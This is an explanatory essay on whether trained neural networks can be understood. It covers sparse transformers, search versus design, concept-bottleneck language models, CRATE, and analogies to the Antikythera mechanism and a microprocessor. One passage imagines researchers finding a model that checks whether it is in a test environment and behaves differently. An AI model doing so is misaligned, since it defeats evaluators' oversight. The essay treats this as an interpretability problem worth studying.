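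Gao also thinks researchers can measure their progress. They can replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its written explanation and see whether the model performs worse. They can test a circuit by replacing activations that should make no difference if the explanation is right. He admits that every existing technique scored exactly zero on the strongest tests, so the field has to use weaker ones. He sees rapid progress on those, mainly in models trained to have few connections.

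A commenter on the post thinks the goal is unattainable because AI systems absorb more detail from the world than any person could hold. Answering even a single question perfectly might require all that detail, since one would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would overturn the answer. This is a strong objection to complete understanding, which Gao concedes may be impossible but considers worth attempting because success would be so valuable. The objection is much weaker against the claim that many of a network's parts have functions people can discover.

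### What would refute the view

Olah and colleagues say that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because understanding a circuit should make it possible to predict the effect of editing its weights. A wrong prediction would refute only the account of that circuit. The general view would be weakened if such predictions kept failing for circuits that researchers thought they understood, or if the readable circuits contributed little and most of a network's performance came from the many small weights that nobody can interpret. Gao's scores of zero do not yet show this, because an incomplete explanation can fail a strict test even if everything in it is true. If much better tools still scored zero on small networks, incompleteness would be a poor explanation for the failure. Proof that important behaviour depends on alien concepts would weaken the general view just as much.

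If universality were false, interpretability researchers could still explain particular networks, but they would have to start again with each new one, and nothing they learned would amount to a design principle. Olah and colleagues compare this to a world in which the cells of every species had completely different components. Biologists there could still study the few species that mattered most to them.

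## The view that a system found by search has no design to recover

The human heart and InceptionV1's curve detectors both have parts with functions, though nobody designed either. Sceptics doubt that trained networks contain many more such parts. They tend to conflate three claims: that no designer chose the network's parts for a purpose, that the network has no clean parts, and that it has no short description. The first is the easiest to establish, and people often assume that the other two follow from it.

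A system found by search can still have parts with separate jobs. Natural selection produced the heart, which has chambers and valves. Whether a system has such parts is also a separate question from whether it can be explained briefly. A soap bubble has no parts with separate jobs, but one sentence explains its shape: surface tension pulls the film into the smallest area that can enclose the air. A bank's software may divide neatly into parts and still take millions of lines to describe. The claims that a neural network has distinct parts and that it can be explained briefly therefore each need their own argument.

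### Designing a thing together with its explanation

Alex Flint argues in *Search versus design* (2020) that designed things have clean parts because of how people design. A designer alternates between construction and factorisation. Construction means putting materials together so that they do something. Factorisation means rearranging the result into pieces that each come with a story, a brief account of what the piece does. For example, a programmer might write a long routine that finds the lowest point of a curve, then separate it from the rest of the code with a note that it takes a curve and a starting point and returns the lowest point. To use the routine after that, the programmer needs to remember only the note.

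The story has to be simple and accurate. Flint uses "simple" to mean easy for a person to grasp, which is different from short. People follow complicated social situations with little effort, but they need training to follow parts of abstract algebra that take only a few lines to state. A story is accurate if someone can treat the piece as though it were that simple without being harmed or surprised. For example, a builder can treat timber as something that bears a load, does not bend and can be cut to any length, without knowing how the sawmill made it.

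Flint calls a thing comprehensible if it has such a story and consists of parts that are themselves comprehensible and take only limited work to join. Because of that limit, someone can check the whole thing piece by piece without keeping much in mind at any point. A car meets this definition, but a tree does not, even after centuries of study. Engineers also pass over designs that would work but nobody could explain, so they don't have to find a story for the finished product afterwards.

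To see whether he really worked like this, Flint took notes every ten minutes for about five hours while writing a small program to set up cloud-computing projects. Most of the time he seemed to be following familiar recipes, and very little felt like a search. At one point a remote service returned an error that normally means the user lacks permission. He spent some time troubleshooting his login before discovering that the service gives the same error for projects that don't exist yet. His simple explanation of how the service worked was inaccurate, and he learned this by building something that relied on it. One person's notes on one small program are weak evidence about design in general, but they do show a designer's explanation changing along with what he was building.

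### A network that sorts numbers

Flint describes search as construction without factorisation. Training steps lower the loss, but none of them reorganises the network into explainable pieces.

He asks readers to imagine needing a program to sort lists of whole numbers, where a single wrong answer would kill many people. They have never heard of a sorting algorithm, so they can either work one out and write it in Python or train a network. The training conditions are nearly ideal because they can generate unlimited examples, know the right answer to each and know exactly what inputs are possible. But even if the network passes every test, the tests included a longest list and a largest number, and nothing guarantees that the network can sort a longer list of larger numbers.

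A simple handwritten program for sorting a list of numbers might look for neighbours in the wrong order, swap them, and repeat until none are left. It turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 3, 2 and then into 1, 2, 3. Each swap reduces the number of out-of-order pairs by exactly one, and a list of n numbers has at most n(n − 1)/2 such pairs, so the program must stop. When it stops, no neighbours are in the wrong order, so the list is sorted. This argument covers every list, including those that nobody tested.

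To trust the network as much as the Python program, Flint would follow numbers through its layers, write fragments of code for what each group of weights seemed to do, and combine them into an account of the whole network. He would then check whether that account described a correct way to sort. Whoever wrote the Python program would have had most of such an account from the start.

One reader of the essay objected that a formal proof would do just as well, because people could trust a program that came with a proof even if they couldn't read the program. This is right about sorting, where a correct answer is easy to define, but a proof helps much less with telling cats from dogs, because nobody can formally define a correct answer for that task.

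### Whether search leaves clean parts

Flint expects a trained network to be tangled because he thinks most possible networks are. Someone reading through every valid Python program would have to read a great many before finding one that a software company would accept, and Flint thinks well-organised networks are just as rare. Training takes no account of organisation, so he expects that even a network that began well organised would probably become less so with each step.

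The rarity of well-organised networks among all possible networks would be a very strong argument if training picked networks at random. But networks that work are also extremely rare, and training routinely finds them. Good organisation could be common among the networks that training reaches if it helps them perform well or makes them easier to improve. Another reader gave a reason to expect this: when a system has separate parts, a search can change one without disrupting the others.

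A search produced animals, which consist of trillions of microscopic machines, yet their structure is intelligible. An animal has a tube for food with organs attached, bones for support, muscles that pull and tendons that transmit the pull. Flint accepts that trees and bodies have subsystems, and suggests that natural selection favours them to some extent because a genome can store only limited information. But he replies that people also need stories about the parts to comprehend a system, and a tree comes without any. This claim is much weaker than the claim that search leaves no parts, and it gives interpretability researchers a reason to write the missing stories.

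Designed things can also lack stories. A reader pointed out that Isaac Newton probably could not have learned much from a pile of smartphones, even though engineers designed them. Flint agreed that designed things can be unreadable and gave badly documented software as an example. In his view, people understand a thing together with its documentation. Newton could have understood a smartphone if he had also received the necessary books, since people born today start out knowing no more about phones than he did.

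### Whether the story is why it works

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked in reply to Flint whether a thing works because of the story about how it works or because of the evaluation used to select it. An engineer chose the oven's thermostat by reasoning about how its metal strip would behave. If that reasoning had been wrong, the oven would probably have overheated, so a working oven is evidence for the engineer's story. A network's weights have the values they do because those values lowered the loss. If somebody later makes up a story about the weights, the network will work equally well whether or not the story is true.

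Christiano added that most things work for a mixture of reasons, since designers also test and revise, and that some things work because they resemble earlier things that worked. Breeding relies almost entirely on evaluation, and for most of the past 10,000 years people improved crops and livestock with very little design.

Flint replied that he had not meant that stories make anything work. An air conditioner doesn't run because of its manual, and somebody could write an accurate manual after the machine was finished. His reply is compatible with what Christiano said. A story found afterwards can be as true as a designer's, but the machine's success is not evidence for it, so it has to be tested separately.

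Researchers have often found that such stories fail. Hendrycks and Hiscott list several cases in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's decision, often looked convincing. But in 2020 researchers set layers of a network to random values and found that the maps from one such method barely changed, so the maps could not have been showing what the network had learned. In another case, researchers saw a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT, a language model, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of sentences.

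### Grown, not crafted

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 2* is headed "Grown, Not Crafted", a phrase about the lack of a designer's intention. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, they describe the code that AI engineers write as machinery for growing an AI. They think that when some experts insist AI is well understood, those experts have in mind the growing process, which they do know a lot about.

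*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* uses Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, as its example of a crafted system. It says Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every number in the program meant, because they would not have put in a number without knowing what it was for.

*A Full Description of an LLM* goes through Llama 3.1 405B, a language model whose 405 billion weights anyone can download. The model begins by turning each word or fragment of a word into a list of 16,384 numbers. Soares spent just over two minutes reading aloud the first 32 numbers for the word "right" and learned nothing about what the word means to the model. People specified the architecture, but they found part of it by search and did not have a reason for everything in it. One formula in each of the model's 126 layers came from researchers who had tried many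 variants to see which worked best. They offered no explanation for its success and attributed it to "divine benevolence".

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Is intelligence understandable in principle?* that AIs work too consistently, in too many areas, for it to be chance, so there must be reasons that can be understood. One of their examples is the research lab Transluce's investigation of why a smaller Llama model said 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The lab had recorded which texts most strongly activated each position in the network and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When the model gave its wrong answer, some of the most active positions were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In dates and verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the lab suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly.

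Yudkowsky found this impressive, though he noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program. The repair is good evidence that the cause of a particular mistake can be found in a grown system, but it shows much less about how the model does arithmetic when it gets the answer right.

*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* allows that no account of a large language model may be both complete and short, because the machinery behind a single behaviour might occur in a thousand different places. It still predicts that people will one day understand intelligence in general, just as they understand fire even though no one may ever be able to predict which ember will float off a burning log first.

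### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the lack of a short description is a reason to expect little from mechanistic interpretability. They class today's models as complex systems, which have huge numbers of components joined by many weak, nonlinear connections. People are complex in the same way and often cannot explain their own choices, such as why they took one parking space over the next, because too many small influences contributed.

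Hendrycks and Hiscott then note that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. Llama 3.1 405B, at two bytes per weight, takes up about 0.8 terabytes, or roughly 800 million kilobytes. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what such a model does, it should be possible to make the model enormously smaller. They also quote a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, discussed why a network decides that an image contains a pedestrian. He said that if there were simple rules for this, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

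Hinton's remark is persuasive about complete sets of simple rules, since people had tried for decades to write them. But a car's full technical documentation would not fit into a paragraph either, and mechanics manage because they can work on one part at a time. The comparison of sizes therefore does not show whether networks have clean parts. It also applies only to explanations meant to be complete. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a car's differential, the gears that let two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. An explanation in terms of gears will not predict what happens once the teeth wear down, but it predicts much else, and it is clear what it leaves out.

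It may not be clear what an explanation of a network leaves out. Hendrycks and Hiscott are most convincing when they argue that much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers, and that risks often arise in these cases. An account of how a car's vision system recognises pedestrians might be right about every ordinary street but fail for somebody pushing a bicycle at night. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that people who look for explanations tend to search for general patterns and may overlook exceptions. These points are a strong argument against treating a summary as a guarantee of safety, but a weaker one against using it to learn why a model makes a common mistake.

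Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons. They point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests to them that individual components reveal little. That may be so, but airliners can also fly after losing an engine, even though each engine has a function.

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 forum post, makes the related argument that even perfect access to an advanced AI's internals would probably not make its behaviour predictable in detail. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in the distant future without simulating every moment in between, but for some systems, such as ecosystems, the only way to find out what they will do may be to let them run. The post argues that advanced AI will probably be like these systems.

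According to the post, coarse predictions can still succeed. Ecologists may be able to forecast roughly which species will make up a forest, even if they cannot tell which tree will fill a particular gap. A commenter made the same point about AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing program. Someone who knew roughly how it worked could predict that it would win, even though nobody can predict its moves without running it. The commenter also imagined researchers discovering that a model was checking whether it was still in a test environment, and that changing the result of the check greatly changed its behavior. The commenter thought this example was unrealistically optimistic, but could not see how the argument ruled it out.

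## The view that understandable networks have to be built that way

Researchers who looked inside a model for a mechanism that checks whether the model is being tested would have to hope that training had left it in a form they could recognise. People who hold the fourth position want to avoid depending on this, so they would decide before training what form a network's parts should take.

The AI researcher David Krueger describes a choice between reverse engineering and engineering. Reverse engineers start from deep learning, which produces advanced systems that people understand poorly, and try to improve the understanding. Engineers start from what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls well-founded AI, which produces systems that people understand but that can do less, and try to make them more capable. Krueger thinks the two approaches can be combined, and he suspects that under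 either one, people may be unable to understand an explanation of a very capable system. If they could understand it, he asks, why couldn't they have engineered the system in the first place? He mentions one possible answer, that recognising a good explanation may be easier than inventing a design, but notes that it assumes people would reliably recognise a good explanation.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes a firmer case for engineering. She thinks it is a mistake to train an opaque model and then produce explanations chosen because they persuade people. She would rather train models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules. One such list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. A person who disputes a prediction can see which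 rule produced it.

Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. A finite dataset cannot determine a single best model, so many models will score almost equally well, and at least one is likely to be readable. This argument is plausible for tables with columns for age and prior offences, but much less so for photographs, where a huge number of good models might include none that a person could read. One kind of image model that Rudin favours compares parts of a picture with parts of labelled training pictures. People can check those comparisons, but the early layers used to make them are still an ordinary network.

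### Cutting most of the connections

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), and its layers read from and write to these lists. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every neuron has a weight for every entry in the list.

OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit came from a transformer with far fewer connections. To train it, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*) kept the weights with the largest magnitude in every part of the network after each training step and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights during the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. A neuron with a handful of connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated computations.

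The models were trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues gave them 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, and looked for the smallest set of components that could do each task with all the others fixed at their average output. The circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. The circuit for the quotation-mark task has nine connections.

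A harder task is deciding whether to end a Python list with one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. In the model Gao and colleagues examined, each opening bracket activates a detector. An attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens, averages the detector's output over the text so far. A later head compares this average with a threshold, and the model writes two brackets if the average is above it.

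Suppose the detector outputs 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. After 20 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 and one gives 0.05, so a threshold of 0.075 separates them. But after 40 tokens, two opening brackets also give an average of 0.05, so the model should wrongly close only one. Gao and colleagues tried longer nested lists, and the model made this mistake. It made the opposite mistake when they put stray opening brackets in a comment before a simple list. Dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists. The explanation therefore predicted an error that also occurs in networks nobody had made sparse, which is strong evidence that it is right.

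The evidence is still narrow. The researchers chose three circuits to study closely because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. They doubt they could have traced the bracket circuit without examples of the task, since its main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network. In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread across several components. More encouragingly, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

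The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Wider models give a better trade-off between ability and readability, but Gao and colleagues have found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ones.

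They hope instead to use sparse models to study dense ones. In one experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, along with maps that translate each model's activations into the other's. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

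Sparsity constrains the form of a network's parts without specifying what they do. Gao and colleagues gave the parts few connections, but each part's function developed during training, and the researchers had to work it out afterwards. In Krueger's terms, they used engineering to make reverse engineering easier.

### Deriving the layers from a goal

Yi Ma's group at the University of California, Berkeley, starts from a statement of what every layer is for. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, argue that a network should represent its input compactly, with tokens of the same kind close together and different kinds well separated. If Z contains the lists of numbers for all the tokens, the network should maximise

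R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

R(Z) is the coding rate, roughly the amount of information needed to store the tokens to a given precision. It is high when the tokens are varied. Rᶜ(Z) is the sum of the coding rates found by projecting the tokens onto each of several learned sets of directions, called subspaces. It is low when the tokens are compact within each subspace. ‖Z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in Z, and λ sets how heavily to penalise them.

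Each layer takes two steps towards this goal. It first changes the tokens by a step of gradient descent on Rᶜ, which should draw similar tokens together, and then makes the result sparser by setting many entries to zero. After some approximation, the first step closely resembles the attention in ordinary transformers. The group calls the resulting network CRATE. Ordinary training still has to find the subspaces, but the derivation gives a reason for each layer's form, and the same reason might apply to other transformers. This would be a design principle in the strict sense, provided that trained layers do what the derivation says.

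Yu and colleagues checked this on 1,000 photographs. In most layers of a trained CRATE, the tokens became both more compact and sparser, as intended, and the effect was stronger after training than before.

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found a problem with the derivation. The coding rate is half the sum of log s over a set of numbers s, each at least 1, which measure how spread out the tokens are. Compressing the tokens means making these numbers smaller. Near s = 1,

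log s ≈ (s − 1) − (s − 1)²/2

but the attention step in CRATE uses only the second term. If s rises from 1.5 to 1.6, that term falls from −0.125 to −0.18, while log s itself rises from 0.41 to 0.47. A step that lowers the second term therefore spreads the tokens out. When Hu and colleagues stacked 12 of these attention steps with random weights, the coding rate went up at every layer.

In complete networks, the second half of each layer may compensate. Before training, the overall objective improved through the first nine layers and then got worse. During training, it got worse at nearly every layer, perhaps because too much compression discards information the task needs. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Yu and colleagues that training helped, though they measured compactness and sparsity separately, in larger networks and on different photographs.

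Hu and colleagues did find that, across many variants of CRATE, the objective predicted generalisation better than several rival measures. They also found that adding it to the training loss improved accuracy. The principle therefore seems connected with why these networks work, even if it misdescribes what their attention steps do.

CRATE was also somewhat less accurate than ordinary transformers. On ImageNet, a version with 22.8 million weights classified 70.8% of photographs correctly, compared with 72.4% for an ordinary vision transformer of about the same size. The largest version, with 77.6 million weights, reached 71.3%, slightly below an ordinary transformer with 5.7 million. *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (2024) reports that a modified CRATE can be made larger and usually becomes more interpretable as it grows. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box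 Language Models* (2024) found that a CRATE trained on text had more interpretable neurons than a standard transformer but was worse at predicting the next token than GPT-2, a model from 2019.

Even a CRATE network that followed its derivation perfectly would leave a lot unexplained. We would know that its seventh layer compresses tokens towards certain subspaces, but not whether any of those subspaces had to do with dogs.

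### Passing predictions through named concepts

A more direct way to get parts with known meanings is to choose the meanings in advance. In 2020, Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models, which first score a set of concepts chosen by people and then compute an answer from the scores. A bird classifier of this kind might score "red breast" and "thin beak", then add up the scores to judge whether the bird is a robin.

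Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs with 8 billion weights. They argue that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so nothing ensures that a tool applied afterwards will find parts that both mean something to people and affect the output. No large enough set of labelled concepts existed, so they used AI to extract tags from millions of documents, merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts and trained a model to label over a trillion tokens of text with them.

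Just before Steerling-8B chooses a token, it splits its internal representation h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a sum of directions for the named concepts, each weighted by how strongly the model detects that concept. u is a similar sum over many more concepts without names, and ε is the remainder. The model's last step is linear, so the score of each possible token is also a sum of contributions from these parts. If the word "ballot" has a score of 6 and the concept of state elections contributes 3.5, removing the concept lowers the score to exactly 2.5.

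The sum is exact only because ε is defined as whatever k and u leave out, and the final representation of any network could be split in the same way. The explanation is therefore informative only if the network relies heavily on the named concepts. To encourage this, Madsen and colleagues randomly switched off parts of ε during training. They report that larger models relied more on concepts and less on the remainder, although some of that increase could come from the concepts without names.

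A named concept may also contain more than its name suggests. People rated how well each label fitted a list of characteristic words, giving the AI's labels an average of 3.98 out of 5 and labels written by other people 3.50. The ratings show that the labels make sense, but not what the model stores under them. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a direction labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Removing it would still change the output by the predicted amount, but the label would mislead anyone checking whether the model used gender.

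Ordinary language models give another reason to be cautious about assigning meanings to directions. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added. The last step of Steerling-8B cannot behave this way, because doubling a concept there doubles its contribution. But the earlier layers, which produce the concept scores, might behave this way. We can therefore see how much each concept contributes to the output, but not how the model arrived at the concept scores. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable.

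### What readability costs

Steerling-8B loses little performance by using concepts. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without them across a roughly 1,000-fold range of training computation. The models with concepts performed slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with scale. On average, Steerling-8B's benchmark scores were within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

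These results don't support Rudin's hope that networks can be made readable without a tradeoff, but they suggest that the size of the tradeoff depends heavily on how much of the network people want to read. Named concepts need little extra compute and mainly explain the last step, whereas sparse weights expose individual connections but need at least a hundred times as much compute. A company could easily use named concepts, which might help it find out why a model kept bringing up politics, but they would be much less help in finding out how the model had recognised a test.

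Training for readability can also produce something that only looks like an explanation. Mike Wu and colleagues trained medical prediction networks so that a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, could imitate their answers. The tree and the network agreed in about 85 to 90% of test cases. But the tree described only the network's outputs, not how it produced them, so it couldn't explain the network's answers in the cases where they disagreed.

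### Letting machines do the designing

In 2020 Flint, who had argued that search leaves out the stories that make designed things comprehensible, proposed automating design. More computing power speeds up search but not design, which goes at the pace of human thought. A machine that could design would build a system piece by piece and write an accurate story about each piece as it went. Rudin wants models that people can understand on sight, like a hammer. Flint would accept more complex ones, since a 3D printer is also easy to understand if it comes with a good manual.

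Flint does not think training could simply search for a system and its manual together. The search would need a measure of whether the manual described how the system really worked, and people don't know how to measure that.

AI systems now write large programs along with their documentation, which is a good part of what Flint wanted. Code also makes the stories easier to check, since anyone can run a single function and see whether it matches its description. Even carefully documented large programs contain mistakes that nobody foresaw, as a commenter on Krueger's post pointed out, so people would still need some of the skills of reverse engineering. The AI that wrote the program is also a trained network, and reading the program doesn't explain how that network works.

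Flint was mainly interested in tasks that people could get a computer to do only by training a network, such as telling cats from dogs. If Lillicrap and Kording are right about how many separate facts object recognition involves, a readable program for it would be extremely long. Flint notes that engineers took only a few years to build search engines with billions of lines of code, but the facts involved in recognising a cat may not divide up as neatly as the jobs in a search engine.

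Some researchers have put readable parts into networks directly. Gao and colleagues gave their sparse models a table of which tokens tend to follow which, so that the other weights did not have to store common pairs, and the models' predictions improved. Gao and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Friedman and colleagues, who trained networks whose circuits resemble programs in RASP, a small language for describing what transformers compute. The hand-written curve detectors went further, but people could write them only after studying a network that already detected curves.

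## What the recovery of lost or unexplained human designs shows

People have sometimes explained how a machine works without help from its makers, who may have died and left no plans or may not have known why it worked. In each case we can ask how much people learned by inspecting the parts, how much they relied on knowing what the makers knew and wanted, and whether they needed a new theory. The answers matter for trained networks because researchers can inspect every part of a network but cannot ask anyone what the parts are for.

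### A calculator with most of its front missing

In 1901, divers brought up lumps of corroded bronze from a ship that sank near the Greek island of Antikythera around 60 BCE. The lumps were the remains of a hand-turned astronomical calculator that showed the positions of the Sun and Moon and predicted eclipses. About a third of it survives, in 82 fragments that contain 30 gearwheels. X-ray scans in 2005 revealed details of the gears and thousands of tiny letters inside the fragments. Researchers now largely agree on the gears that drive the Moon's pointer and the dials on the back.

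The Moon's gears show how inspection and astronomy work together. Wright (2025), in *The Antikythera Mechanism as a Mechanical Artefact*, gives numbers of teeth that amount to

64/38 × 48/24 × 127/32 = 254/19

Each fraction is the number of teeth on a driving gear over the number on the gear it drives. Two more gears of equal size only reverse the direction. The first gear turns once a year, so the pointer turns 254 times in 19 years. Greek astronomers knew that the Moon goes round the zodiac 254 times in that period. Someone who also knew this could recognise at once a ratio that would look peculiar from the tooth counts alone.

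The gears for the planets are nearly all missing. *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth, Higgon and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs them using two numbers. In 2016, researchers had read 462 in an inscription's section on Venus and 442 in its section on Saturn.

These numbers are useful only to someone who knows how ancient astronomers described planets. Seen from Earth, a planet regularly stops, moves backwards against the stars and then goes forwards again. The time it takes to return to the same position relative to the Sun is its synodic cycle. Babylonian astronomers recorded how many cycles fit into a whole number of years. For Venus they had a rough relation, 5 cycles in 8 years, and a much better one, 720 cycles in 1,151 years. The inscription's 462 years contain 289 cycles. In years per cycle, the three relations are

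8/5 = 1.6

1151/720 ≈ 1.59861

462/289 ≈ 1.59862

The relation in the inscription is almost identical to the better Babylonian one, but a craftsman can build it. In a gear train, every prime factor of the ratio has to divide the number of teeth on some gear. Since 1,151 is prime, the Babylonian relation would need a gear with at least 1,151 teeth, whereas the planetary gears needed fewer than 100 teeth to fit the available space. The relation in the inscription has small factors, because 289 = 17 × 17 and 462 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 11. Saturn's relation, 427 cycles in 442 years, also has small factors, because 427 = 7 × 61 and 442 = 2 × 13 × 17.

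Shared factors save gears. Leaving out gears that do not affect the ratio, the reconstructed trains for Venus and Mercury are

Venus: 51/44 × 34/63 = 289/462

Mercury: 51/72 × 89/20 = 1513/480

Both trains begin with the same 51-tooth gear, fixed at the centre of the machine. It can serve both planets because 51 = 3 × 17, and 17 divides both 289 and 1,513. Without a shared factor, each planet would probably have needed its own central gear, and the reconstruction already fits nine layers into a space 15 millimetres deep. A central gear with 56 teeth (8 × 7) similarly serves Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, whose numbers of cycles are all multiples of 7. For Saturn, 56/52 × 61/68 gives exactly 427/442.

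Freeth and colleagues suggest that the designer found such relations by adding known ones together. Doubling the more accurate Babylonian relation for Venus and adding the rough one gives 1,445 cycles in 2,310 years, and dividing both numbers by 5 gives 289 in 462. On this account, the designer kept the relations that were accurate, had small factors and shared a factor with another planet's relation. The inscription's numbers for the other planets are unreadable, so Freeth and colleagues used the same criteria to fill them in. This left one candidate each for Mercury and Mars, and very few for Jupiter. The criteria are design principles in the strict sense because they apply to every planet and explain the number of teeth on a gear.

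The surviving metal limited where the gears could go. The main wheel has holes and flattened areas on its spokes, and the remains of pillars that once held plates in front of it. A separate fragment contains a 63-tooth gear with a disc attached. In the reconstruction, this is the last gear in the Venus train, and a pin on the disc moves a slotted arm back and forth to imitate the planet's reversals. The disc is the right size for Venus, which is impressive, but Freeth and colleagues knew about the gear when they designed the train, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

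### Conjectures and later tests

No direct evidence survives of the gears for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, and Freeth and colleagues do not claim that their model is a replica. Wright, who built the first working model with planets, says that their version may be closer to correct than his own, but he reserves judgement on some features until somebody has tested them in practice. In a reply to readers of Scientific American, Freeth acknowledged that it is hard to see how anyone could have made the machine's nested tubes without a lathe.

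The ring around the planets in the reconstruction, which represents the 365-day Egyptian calendar, already looks doubtful. Part of such a ring survives, with a row of small holes beneath it. Woan and Bayley (2024), in *An improved calendar ring hole-count for the Antikythera mechanism*, used the positions of 79 holes to estimate that the full circle had 354 or 355, and concluded that 365 was not plausible. Twelve lunar months last about 354 days, so the ring may have shown a lunar year. Wright struggles to see why a machine built around such an accurate value for the length of the year would include such a crude calendar, and he warns that the ring could have come from a different instrument.

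The count is stronger evidence against a rival proposal about the main wheel. *Is there something missing from the Antikythera Mechanism?* (2024) proposes that some of the wheel's holes held gears for a small dial that reminded the user to move the calendar ring by one day every four years. Such a reminder makes sense only for a 365-day calendar.

There is also some doubt about whether the machine ran at all. Szigety and Arenas (2025), in *The Impact of Triangular-Toothed Gears on the Functionality of the Antikythera Mechanism*, simulated the better-known gears, leaving out those for the planets, and included tooth-spacing errors that an earlier researcher had measured from the scans. The simulated machine jammed in 90% of runs, and its gear trains stopped after 121 to 234 days on average, depending on the train. Szigety and Arenas think it unlikely that someone built such a complex device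 that didn't work, and they suspect that corrosion and the limits of the scans made the errors look larger than they were. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the machine had a maker who wanted it to run.

Even when we know what a machine was for, some of its parts can be puzzling. One dial on the back has to turn 5 times in 19 years, and a single pair of gears with 25 and 95 teeth would achieve this. The actual train is

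64/38 × 53/96 × 15/53 = 5/19

where the two 53s cancel out. Wright thinks that the machine originally had no dials on the back. On his account, someone later added a 53-tooth gear to drive a device that varies the Moon's speed, which does need a factor of 53. Someone then extended the same train to the new back dials and had to remove the factor again. Comparable parts of the machine also differ in workmanship, which supports the idea that it had more than one maker. If Wright is right, the explanation for the cancelled factor lies in the machine's history, much as selective neurons in an image classifier can be left over from early training.

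### A microprocessor treated as a brain

Neuroscientists can seldom check whether their methods have led them to the right explanation of a brain, because nobody knows what the right explanation is. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried those methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand at every level. It contains 3,510 transistors, which are electrical switches, and was used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console.

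The chip works through a list of instructions in memory. One instruction might be to add two numbers in the chip's registers, which are small stores for the numbers it is working on. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the registers and an arithmetic unit, which does the addition. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of simple logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience methods would lead to a description like this.

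They simulated the chip starting up three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). In one experiment they imitated brain damage by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture. The damage made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two games for 200, and stopped only one for 186. (These figures add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) The 186 transistors carry out simple functions, such as part of an addition, that have nothing to do with any particular game. Presumably only one game's opening happened to depend on each of them. But a researcher who knew nothing about the chip might conclude that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors".

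The other methods also produced results that looked meaningful. The activity of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although none of those that Jonas and Kording examined had a direct role in setting brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brains, but they were by-products of the computation. A test of which regions influence which others correctly showed that the decoder affects the registers, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator register's influence on the other registers. When Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Those signals are important, but finding them does not reveal that the chip decodes instructions or contains an adder.

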